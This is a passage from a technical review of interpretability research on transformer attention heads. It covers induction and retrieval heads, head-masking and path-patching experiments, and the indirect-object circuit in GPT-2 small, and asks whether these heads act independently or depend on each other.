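If all three start at 0.1, the slope for $a$ is about 0.01 in size, because $b$ and $c$ are still small. The slopes for $b$ and $c$ are just as small, so the loss barely moves at first. As each number grows, it steepens the slopes for the other two, and the loss drops suddenly. If the experimenter clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, the slope for $a$ starts at 0.9 in size and the loss falls smoothly. Singh and colleagues used vectors instead of single numbers, but the reasoning is the same. A plateau followed by a sudden drop suggests that at least two unlearned parts still depend on each other.

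They applied this test to a model with one active head in layer 2:

- Clamping one layer-1 head's attention to the preceding token changed little. The loss still had a plateau and then a drop.
- Clamping everything that layer 1 supplies for the match shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000, but didn't remove it.
- Clamping the induction head's attention to the right label left only the copying to learn. The loss then fell smoothly.
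- Clamping both layer 1 and the copying left only the matching to learn, and the loss again fell almost smoothly.

From these results, Singh and colleagues identify three parts that have to develop together: passing the previous token forward, matching it, and copying the label, with the last two in the same head. Using more characters delayed the matching but not the copying, and using more labels did the reverse. The sudden change thus depends partly on a relation between heads and partly on a relation inside one head, and measurements of whole heads can't separate the two.

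### Thousands of associations in the same number of heads

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) again used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, but heads in the same layer no longer looked additive. This time there were 12,800 classes of character, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The prompt still contained a matching character and its label, so the model could either look up the answer by induction or learn which label goes with each class.

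It did both, starting with induction. Later it learned to attend to whichever label in the prompt had belonged to the character during training, even if that label now followed a different character. The researchers tracked the change by swapping the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the model gave the label that now followed the character, and by the end it gave the label it had learned.

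Most of the change happened in layer 1, where heads switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to their own position. To check this, Singh and colleagues put the final layer-2 weights into earlier snapshots of the model. Snapshots from after the first stage of training behaved much as they had before the swap, so the same layer-2 heads could do either kind of lookup, depending on what layer 1 supplied. This is strong evidence for the coordinated-heads view, since a layer-2 head's weights don't alone determine what it retrieves.

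The trained model depended heavily on layer 1. Removing layer 1's effect on the layer-2 keys alone reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its effect on the values alone reduced it to 59.3%. Guessing would give 50%. But a one-layer model learned the same final strategy just as well, so a serial dependency in a trained model doesn't mean that the task requires one.

The eight heads in layer 2 attended similarly on average, but could differ considerably on the same sequence. Only about 80% of their attention went to the correct label. Singh and colleagues sharpened the attention of one head at a time, increasing the share that went to the label it already attended to most. This improved accuracy when that head was the only one active in its layer, but often made the model worse when all eight were active.

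They take this as a sign that the heads store the 12,800 associations jointly, with each head contributing to many of them. They call the evidence preliminary and contrast these heads with the additive heads of their earlier model.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the layer-2 heads don't receive each other's output as input in either model. Suppose that on one sequence, head A favours the wrong label by 1 and the other heads together favour the right one by 1.5. The right label wins by 0.5. If sharpening doubles A's preference, the wrong label wins by 0.5, even though the outputs are still summed in the same way. A alone would get this sequence wrong with or without sharpening, so sharpening adds an error only when the other heads are present. In this example, the heads don't communicate, but training has adjusted them to offset each other's errors.

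The data could explain why this happened in only one of the models. With 50 characters and random labels, one general rule solves the task, and the earlier experiments showed that a single layer-2 head can learn it. With 12,800 fixed pairs and only eight dimensions per head, each head may make many errors, and the others can compensate if their errors differ. The tests also differed, since the 2024 evidence for additivity comes from switching heads on and off, while the 2025 evidence against it comes from sharpening them. Sharpening the heads of the 2024 model while all are active would show how much of the conflict comes from the difference in tests.

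### From two layers to large models

Removing an induction head can change what later heads do in a deeper model, but a two-layer model has no heads after its induction heads. MLPs can also combine the outputs of several heads non-additively. Olsson and colleagues give the example of an MLP that normally uses two heads but works reasonably well with either one. The additive results from two-layer models are therefore weak evidence about large ones.

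The dependence on an earlier head is more likely to hold in larger models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes it as part of how induction heads work. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and the gain from context again appeared together in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But they had only about 15 snapshots of each of these models and ran no ablations on them. They also note that larger models can use other kinds of composition, which might account for more of the gain.

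Heads in larger models may also do more than one job. In a 40-layer model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another matched entries by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and gave about 65% of its attention to the right earlier examples. A head labeled an induction head in such a model may depend on different earlier components for different prompts.

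### Fewer, wider heads

In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) varied the number of attention heads while keeping the total size of the attention layers the same. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. In three quarters of the layers, heads could attend only to the last 512 tokens, and these layers were identical in all versions. In the remaining layers, heads could attend to the whole prompt, and the researchers used either heads of width 128, half as many of width 256, or a quarter as many of width 512.

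The retrieval test was RULER, a benchmark that includes several needle-in-a-haystack tasks, with prompts of about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens. From the narrowest heads to the widest, the 3-billion-parameter models scored 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9 out of 100, and the smaller models averaged 31.3, 35.5 and 41.2. Training loss and scores on short tasks differed little, so the wider heads seem to help with retrieval in particular. However, each 3-billion-parameter model had only one run, and the three runs of each smaller design varied widely.

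Tokui and colleagues also widened the queries and keys separately from the values in the smaller model. With eight heads per layer, queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128 scored 37.8 on average, while swapping these widths gave 31.3. Extra width apparently helps more with finding the right position than with copying what is there.

The researchers counted a head as a retrieval head if it reached 0.1 on Wu and colleagues' retrieval score. For the smaller models, the counts and RULER scores in the three runs were:

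| Width of each head | Heads that can attend to the whole prompt | Retrieval heads in runs 1, 2 and 3 | RULER scores in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 9, 6, 6 | 25.5, 40.1, 28.2 |
| 256 | 48 | 7, 9, 9 | 38.0, 37.1, 31.3 |
| 512 | 24 | 9, 4, 6 | 40.8, 47.3, 35.6 |

The average number of retrieval heads stays between six and nine while the total number of heads falls by three quarters, so retrieval heads rise from about 7% to 26% of the total. The percentage of heads that carry out retrieval therefore depends partly on how the designers divided up the attention layers.

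The number of retrieval heads is similar at every width, which could mean that retrieval needs a certain number of separate heads. But heads of different widths are not equivalent, since one wide head may do work that several narrow heads would otherwise share. The combined width of the retrieval heads grows from about 900 dimensions in the narrowest design to about 3,200 in the widest. The count is also a poor guide to how well a model retrieves. The run with only four retrieval heads has the best score in the table, and a run with nine has the worst.

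Another experiment shows that a head's retrieval score also depends on the rest of the model. Tokui and colleagues trained models on short texts, then on long ones with the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention head frozen. In the models with heads of width 128, the average number of retrieval heads still rose from 4 to 7, the same as without freezing. Small scaling factors on the queries and keys could still change, but otherwise the new retrieval heads came from changes outside the heads, in components such as the embeddings and MLPs. The average RULER score of these models was no better than before the training on long texts, when the researchers had tested them with attention scores adjusted for long prompts. In the models with heads of width 512, the same procedure raised the average by 7.4 points.

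Tokui and colleagues didn't remove any heads, so their results can't show whether the retrieval heads depend on each other or whether wider heads make such dependence less common.

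## Removing retrieval heads from large models

Wu and colleagues identified and removed retrieval heads in 2024, and later searches for such heads usually start from their method. Their results are the strongest evidence that a small set of heads carries out retrieval.

### The retrieval score

The score measures how often a head attends to the token that the model is writing. At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying the new token if two things are true. The token must belong to the needle, and the position with the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle and hold that same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

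$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. Suppose the needle has 10 tokens and the model repeats them all. If a head's highest attention weight falls on the matching token at six of the ten steps, the head scores 0.6 on this prompt. If it scores 0.6 on a third of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.2. A head that copies the same two tokens on every prompt also averages 0.2, so the average can't show whether a head helps with every needle or only some.

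The score also counts only a head's highest attention weight. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the right token and 41% to the first token of the text gets no credit. The score doesn't measure what the head writes to the residual stream. And no head gets credit for a token that the model fails to produce, so the score partly reflects how well the rest of the model works.

Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from four families, ranging from 6 to 34 billion parameters, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

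Models that share an origin also share their retrieval heads. The heads' retrieval scores in Llama-2-7B and a version trained further on long texts had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which probably started from Mistral's weights. Between families the correlation was close to zero, as would be expected even if their heads worked in the same way, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 of layer 16 need not have the same function in two models trained separately.

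### Masking the highest-scoring heads

Wu and colleagues then disabled, or "masked", heads in order of retrieval score, starting with the highest. The long-text version of Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 on the needle test with the top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Masking about 50 of the top heads, or roughly 5% of the total, lowered the scores of all three models in this experiment to below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less at every step.

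Once Wu and colleagues had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, the model began to give partial answers, such as ones that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. As they masked more heads, the model increasingly made up an answer. They suggest that each head holds a small piece of the needle.

Similarly, when the intact model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text instead of the needle. The researchers take this as evidence that these heads determine whether the answer is accurate. But the same pattern would appear if the retrieval heads relied on an earlier component that failed to mark the needle. An induction head that finds no match also attends to the first token, so the retrieval heads would look inactive even though the fault was elsewhere.

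Masking retrieval heads also hurts performance on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored about 56 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, both with no heads masked and with random heads masked. Masking 50 retrieval heads reduced this to 47.5, and masking 100 reduced it to 32.3. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solved step by step, masking 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%. Masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%, so the damage is less specific to retrieval heads there than in the needle test.

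### Scoring attention from the question

Later researchers changed the score and found different heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured attention from the question instead of from the answer. For a question with tokens $q$ and relevant passages with tokens $D^*$, a head's score is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\; \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

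A head's score is the share of its attention given to the relevant passages, averaged over the words of the question. A head can score well without attending to the exact token that the model will write. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads. They detected these heads with just 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of questions about long chat histories.

Masking the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its heads, almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Masking the top 32 heads on Wu's score did much less damage, although that score comes from the needle test itself. Only 8 heads were in both sets.

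This result weakens the claim that copying heads are mainly responsible for retrieval, but it leaves open how QRHeads affect the answer. Whatever a head writes at a word of the question stays at that position unless a later head moves it. If QRHeads matter because of what they do at the question, later heads must move their output. But masking disables a head at every position, including those where the model writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues would have to mask the heads at the question only, and then at the answer only, to find out which matters.

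Other comparisons show that the set of retrieval heads depends on how researchers look for it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which studies how a common position encoding affects these heads, compared two detectors. Of the heads that either detector chose, both chose 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. By the same measure, the overlap between QRHeads and Wu's heads is 8 out of 56, or 14%. The number of heads found also varied with text length and the threshold, from 81 to 95 in the OLMo model.

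Which heads carry out retrieval also depends on the task. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) computed retrieval scores for several tasks and found that the heads for question answering differed considerably from those for a summarising task. Scores also differed between two parts of the summarising task, citing a document's number and finding the relevant statement inside the document. The scores for citing were closer to those for question answering.

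### Scoring what a head writes

Attention shows where a head reads, but not what it adds to the residual stream. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tried to measure both. They used NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model has to understand the needle to find the answer. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". Wu's score doesn't count this as retrieval, because the token the head attends to differs from the token it promotes. The highest Wu score of any head fell from 0.97 on the standard needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

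Their method, LOCOS, starts with how much a head raises the logit of the right token $y$ by attending to position $j$:

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The vector $u_y$ is the row of the model's last matrix that produces the logit of $y$. LOCOS adds up $\phi_j$ over the $n$ tokens of the needle and subtracts the sum over the rest of the $N$ tokens, scaled down to the needle's length:

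$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Gema and colleagues give an example with made-up but typical numbers. A 3,000-token text contains a 12-token needle, and a head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from the needle and 58.3 from everything else. Scaling the second number to the needle's length gives 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The scaling matters because the head adds more in total from outside the needle, but about 20 times as much per token from inside it.

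To test the selected heads, the researchers replaced each head's query with its average over 50 prompts. The head can then no longer search for anything in particular, and its attention spreads roughly evenly over the text. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences with those in the right answer. In Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
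| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by Wu's score on the needle test | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Disabling the top 50 heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Measuring what a head writes usually identified important heads better than measuring attention alone. When the same formula used only the attention weights, disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B left a score of 0.148. But the attention-only version did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

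One objection is that the test is circular, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the right answer. Disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues answered this by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they argue also contribute strongly to the right answer, but from outside the needle. Disabling these heads had little effect, which suggests that it matters where a head's contribution comes from.

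However, this control may not test the objection, because a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the logit of the right answer. In the example above, a head would have to add 249 units from outside the needle to reduce its score by 1, but only subtract 1 unit from inside it. Many of the lowest-scoring heads may therefore suppress the right answer, and no one would expect removing them to hurt retrieval.

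Disabling the LOCOS heads left accuracy on simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training near normal, so these heads don't just write answers in general. In Qwen3-8B, disabling them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which asks where an object ended up in a long story. The pattern was less clear in other models. Across six models and these two tasks, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

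### What LOCOS suggests about other heads

The "Yuki" example suggests that heads depend on each other. The words "Eiffel Tower" don't determine who lives next to it. If a head attends only to those words and writes "Yuki", the vector at that position must already contain the name, and only an earlier attention head could have moved it there, which would be value composition. LOCOS attributes the whole contribution to the later head because its formula starts from the vector $x_j$ and doesn't account for how the name got into it.

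Gema and colleagues also tested whether their heads matter individually. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored the normal output of one head at a time, and measured how much the logit difference recovered. The ten heads that produced the most recovery included only two of the top ten by LOCOS in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Although LOCOS scores each head separately, they conclude that the heads it selects are important as a group and that readers shouldn't assume each one matters alone.

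Weak effects from restoring single heads fit better with heads that each supply part of the answer, or that need each other's output, than with one explanation they offer, that parallel paths compensate when a single head is missing. Compensation would explain a weak effect from removing one head, but their test restores one head instead. If two heads were backups for each other, restoring either would be enough, and both would look important. The weak effects could also mean that LOCOS overrates some heads whose contribution later layers cancel.

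In models that process images, many of the heads that attend to the relevant input are also not the ones whose output best identifies it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four such models several pictures and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by how reliably each attended to the right picture, and again by how well a small trained network could identify the picture from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads on each list were on both, and disabling these shared heads had the most consistent effect. They come closest to the independent-heads view, since each one both finds the picture and passes on information about it. If a head's output identifies the picture but the head doesn't attend mainly to it, the head may be reading information that an earlier head moved.

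### Removing one head at a time

Removing one head at a time tests the independent-heads view more directly. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) did this for each head in LongChat-7B, a model for long texts, and measured how accurately the model found the number on a named line among many similar lines. Some removals raised or lowered accuracy by around 20 percentage points or more.

The researchers then adjusted groups of heads together. With 31,000 tokens of text, the intact model answered 32% of questions correctly. Weakening all the apparently harmful heads by 10% raised this to 56%, and also strengthening the helpful heads by 10% raised it further. Training a separate multiplier for each head on 50 artificial examples brought accuracy to 80%.

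These results show that a single head can greatly affect retrieval and that heads can have opposing effects. They fit an additive account, in which some heads raise the logit of the right answer and others raise the logit of a wrong one. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model wrote 24856 instead of 24819. Just before the mistake, "5" and "1" both had high logits, so a small change in one head's contribution could have reversed their order. Small contributions can therefore change accuracy a lot when the model is close to choosing a different answer.

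But an additive account doesn't explain how each head has its effect. The head whose removal helped most was in the second of 32 layers. A head that early could raise the logit of a wrong digit directly, but it could just as easily affect the answer by changing what later heads read. The experiment also can't show whether the effects add up, because it removed single heads completely but weakened the groups by only 10%.

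*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) compared architectures by removing one head at a time. The models had to look up a value in a dictionary of 20 entries, and each head was tested on 1,000 prompts. In Llama models, which are ordinary transformers, the most important heads were mostly in the upper layers. The effects were smaller and more spread out in models built largely from state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Backup heads, which take over when another head is removed, could also make the effects of single removals look small.

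### Different heads in different models

Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, asked whether retrieval is organised the same way in different models. They wrote eight tasks on extracting facts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the financial regulator. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the query-focused heads for each task, disabled the top heads for one task and tested the model on all eight.

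Within a model, disabling the heads for one task usually impaired performance on the others too. This suggests a shared pool of heads for extracting facts, at least from documents of one kind. The models had little in common in which task's heads were most damaging to remove. After the researchers corrected for the number of heads removed, the results in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The models were more similar in which tasks were impaired, with 18% to 59% of the variation in common.

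A likely reason is that some tasks are harder. If a model can barely find a particular figure in a filing, losing any useful head may make it fail. The drop in accuracy then depends on the task as well as on the heads, which makes it harder to use the drop to measure what a head contributes.

Anand and colleagues also restored the normal outputs of the disabled heads, which recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability that the right answer had lost. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers didn't. The comparison within layers rules out the possibility that any head at the right depth would do. However, they restored the heads as a group, so the experiment shows that the group supplies what is missing but not what each head contributes.

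### Training a model against its masked copy

If retrieval heads are responsible for retrieval, strengthening them should improve it. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They gave the same instructions to a normal model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the normal model to prefer its own responses to the copy's.

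On HELMET, a set of tests for long texts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. The gains were largest on tasks that require referring back to documents, such as writing with citations, where the score rose from 3.09 to 5.25. But masking random non-retrieval heads also produced useful training data and raised the overall score to 47.19, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on masking retrieval heads specifically.

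The benefit varied between models. Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.89 points at the same length, slightly less than when the researchers masked random heads. Ma and Okazaki link the difference to how concentrated the retrieval scores are. In Llama-3.1, a small number of heads have high scores, so masking 40 of them makes the copy much worse and gives a clear contrast to learn from. In Qwen3 and one of the two Olmo-3 models they tested, the scores are more spread out, and the researchers say the remaining heads "collectively compensate" for the masked ones.

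Compensation is only one explanation. Suppose retrieval depends on 200 heads that each add the same small amount. Masking 79 of them, the number that Ma and Okazaki masked in Qwen3, would leave about 60% of the total even if the remaining heads didn't change what they do. If a few heads contributed most of the total, the same procedure would remove more. The finding suggests that models differ in how many heads share the task, but it comes from only four models, and the researchers didn't measure whether the unmasked heads changed their output.

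### Why masking a ranked set leaves the question open

Most of these experiments disable the top-ranked heads and compare the damage with that from disabling random heads. They show convincingly that the top-ranked group matters more than most groups of the same size. But they can't show whether the heads in the group work independently, depend on each other or act as backups, as in the example of the three models with the same joint result. Plotting performance against the number of masked heads can't show this either.

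Take an invented test with ten prompts and five retrieval heads, which the experimenter masks in order. In all of the following models, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally 0%:

- **Additive.** Each head adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt. The intact model has a difference of 0.5 on two prompts, 1.5 on two others, and so on up to 4.5. Each masked head pushes two more prompts below zero.
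- **Serial.** Every prompt needs one of the five heads and another head that reads its output. Two prompts depend on head 1, two on head 2, and so on. Each masked head breaks the chain for two more prompts.
- **Redundant.** On two prompts only head 1 can find the answer. On two others either head 1 or head 2 can, and on the last two any of the five can. Each masked head removes the last remaining option for two more prompts.

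Removing head 2 alone would reveal the redundant model, because accuracy would stay at 100% in that model but fall to 80% in the others. Experiments that always remove the top-ranked head first miss this difference. Looking at individual prompts would help separate the additive and serial models, because removing head 1 alone would break the same two prompts as removing head 2 alone in the additive model, but different ones in the serial model. Confirming the serial model would still require path patching.

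The comparison with random heads shows only that the ranking is better than chance. A group of 50 heads can pass this test because ten of them can each carry out retrieval alone, or because one is essential and the other 49 do nothing.

### Adding up single and joint effects

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) provides data for a rough version of the missing comparison, although for calculation rather than retrieval from long texts. Quirke searched three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the heads whose removal most harmed answers to a particular kind of question. For each kind, the paper reports how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, in nats, when each of the top five heads was removed alone and when all five were removed together.

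Adding up the single effects and subtracting the sum from the joint effect extends the interaction formula from two heads to five:

| Model and task | Sum of five single losses | Loss without all five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | −0.021 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | −0.018 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | −0.111 |
| Qwen, properties of digits | 0.286 | 0.242 | −0.044 |
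| Llama, properties of digits | 0.631 | 0.545 | −0.086 |
| Mistral, properties of digits | 0.718 | 0.543 | −0.175 |

The joint loss from removing the heads together is 76% to 95% of the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, so the effects are mostly additive. The joint loss is smaller than the sum in all six cases, as would happen with serial dependencies. The results show no sign that the heads mainly act as backups for each other, which would make the joint loss larger than the sum. But interactions between some pairs of heads may cancel out in the totals. Choosing heads by the loss from removing each one alone also tends to leave out backups, because removing a backup does little damage until another head is missing.

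### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Quirke mainly asked what researchers can conclude about a head's role from removal and repair. The paper distinguishes four kinds of evidence. A head is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. Its output is decodable if a simple classifier can read information about the task from it. Repair means restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage. Transfer means moving the output into a different prompt also moves the computation. Wu and colleagues provide evidence that retrieval heads are necessary, and Anand and colleagues add evidence of repair.

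In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about clock times, but by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. A classifier could identify the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs with 77% to 91% accuracy across the tasks in this model. Restoring the most important head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, compared with 6% when the output was restored only where the model gave its answer. By the usual standards, this head seems to carry information about the requested calculation.

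Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for a later time into a matching prompt that asked for an earlier one. If the output carried the instruction to add, the model should now favour the result of addition on the second prompt. The log-probability of that result rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats when the copied output came from another prompt that asked for subtraction. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. The head seems to carry general information about its prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

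The comparison that exposed this is one of four controls:

- The two prompts ask for the same computation but differ in other ways. A similar effect means that the head's output carries general context.
- The two prompts have the same answer but ask for different computations. A similar effect means that the output carries something about the answer.
- The prompt receives its own normal output. Nothing should change, so this checks the procedure.
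- The prompt receives a random change of the same size. A similar effect means that almost any disturbance would do.

Six heads and two groups of five heads had passed the repair test, undoing at least 82% of the damage while the model read the prompt. None passed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect on the second prompt, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and the rest did no better than the controls.

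The failures would mean little if the method could never detect a transferable state, so Quirke tried it where one was known to exist. Averaging a model's internal activity over several worked examples gives a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector while Qwen processed a prompt that didn't specify the task raised its success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the tests on attention heads required such an override. In a small model trained for the purpose, an override worked in one of three training runs, raising success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. That test changed the residual stream rather than the output of a single head.

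Quirke doesn't rule out that the heads contain transferable state. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, each task had 25 questions, and the head results lack complete statistical tests. MLPs, directions in the residual stream or other combinations of heads might carry out the computation instead.

The coordinated-heads view could explain why a head's output works when restored in its original prompt but fails when moved to a different one. In the original prompt, all the other heads still produce outputs that fit with the restored one, while in a different prompt their outputs specify a different calculation. If the model needs compatible outputs from several heads, moving one wouldn't be enough. But a head that independently tracks general context would also pass the repair test and fail the transfer test.

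## Tracing what one head passes to another

Path patching can show whether one particular head uses another's output. Researchers have applied it most thoroughly to short sentences in GPT-2 small. Studies of larger models describe similar chains of heads, but in several, the researchers inferred the links between heads without testing them.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Here "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. It is a case of retrieval from context, because both names are in the prompt and the model has to copy the right one. The task can be solved by ignoring any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's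 by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads do most of the work:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example | What their output affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark "went" as the word after the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Mainly values of the S-inhibition heads |
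| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy it | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits | Logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing | Logits |

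The duplicate-token and induction heads both detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. They write this information at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) carry it to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". In the standard account, induction heads predict the next word, but in this circuit their output serves as a signal about position.

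### Working backwards from the answer

The researchers started with the logits and asked at each step which heads supply the ones they had already found. To find the heads that change the name movers' queries, for example, they ran the model four times for each candidate:

1. They ran it on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", and saved the candidate's output.
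2. They ran it on the original sentence and saved the output of every head.
3. They ran the original sentence again with the candidate's output from step 1, while holding all other heads at their outputs from step 2. They recorded the queries that the name movers would form.
4. They ran the original sentence once more and replaced only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones.

Any drop in the logit difference in step 4 must come through the name movers' queries. Step 3 holds the other heads fixed, which rules out routes through those heads. The MLPs still recompute, though, so a link between two heads may include an MLP that transforms the signal.

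Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, caused a clear drop. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Using the same procedure, they found that the S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and that the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. They tested each of these links directly rather than inferring them from attention patterns.

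### A pointer to the wrong name

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid, or which position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from other sentences. In some of these sentences, "Mary" and the first "John" had changed places, so the position signal pointed to the wrong name. In others, the repeated name was an unrelated one, or was "Mary" instead of "John". The logit differences were:

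| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before. The name movers still work, but they copy the wrong name. This is strong evidence for the coordinated-heads view, because the name they retrieve depends on what the S-inhibition heads pass to them.

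The effects of the two signals roughly add up. If $P$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, then the logit difference is approximately

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. So signals can make additive contributions even in a circuit where one head depends on another.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that came from changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position produced less than 8% of that drop. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their place in the text, since taking it from sentences with a longer opening made almost no difference.

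Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design sentences that should mislead the model. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, mentioning the correct answer, "Mary", twice should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. The researchers admit that someone could have predicted this without knowing the circuit.

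### What the circuit leaves out

When Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the logit difference fell only from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. When they also removed the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the difference fell to 0.24, even though every head that copies names was still in place.

A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether both respond in the same way. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them. The circuit evidently doesn't capture all the ways the model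 does the task or fails at it.

Another gap is that the circuit shows how information moves between words but not what the MLPs do to it. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them gave a logit difference of −1.1.

### Retrieval after a swap

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) applied path patching to models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used prompts like this one: Box R contains the rabbit, Box S contains the sock and Box T contains the toy. The model must then swap the items in Box S and Box R and say what Box R contains. The answer is "sock".

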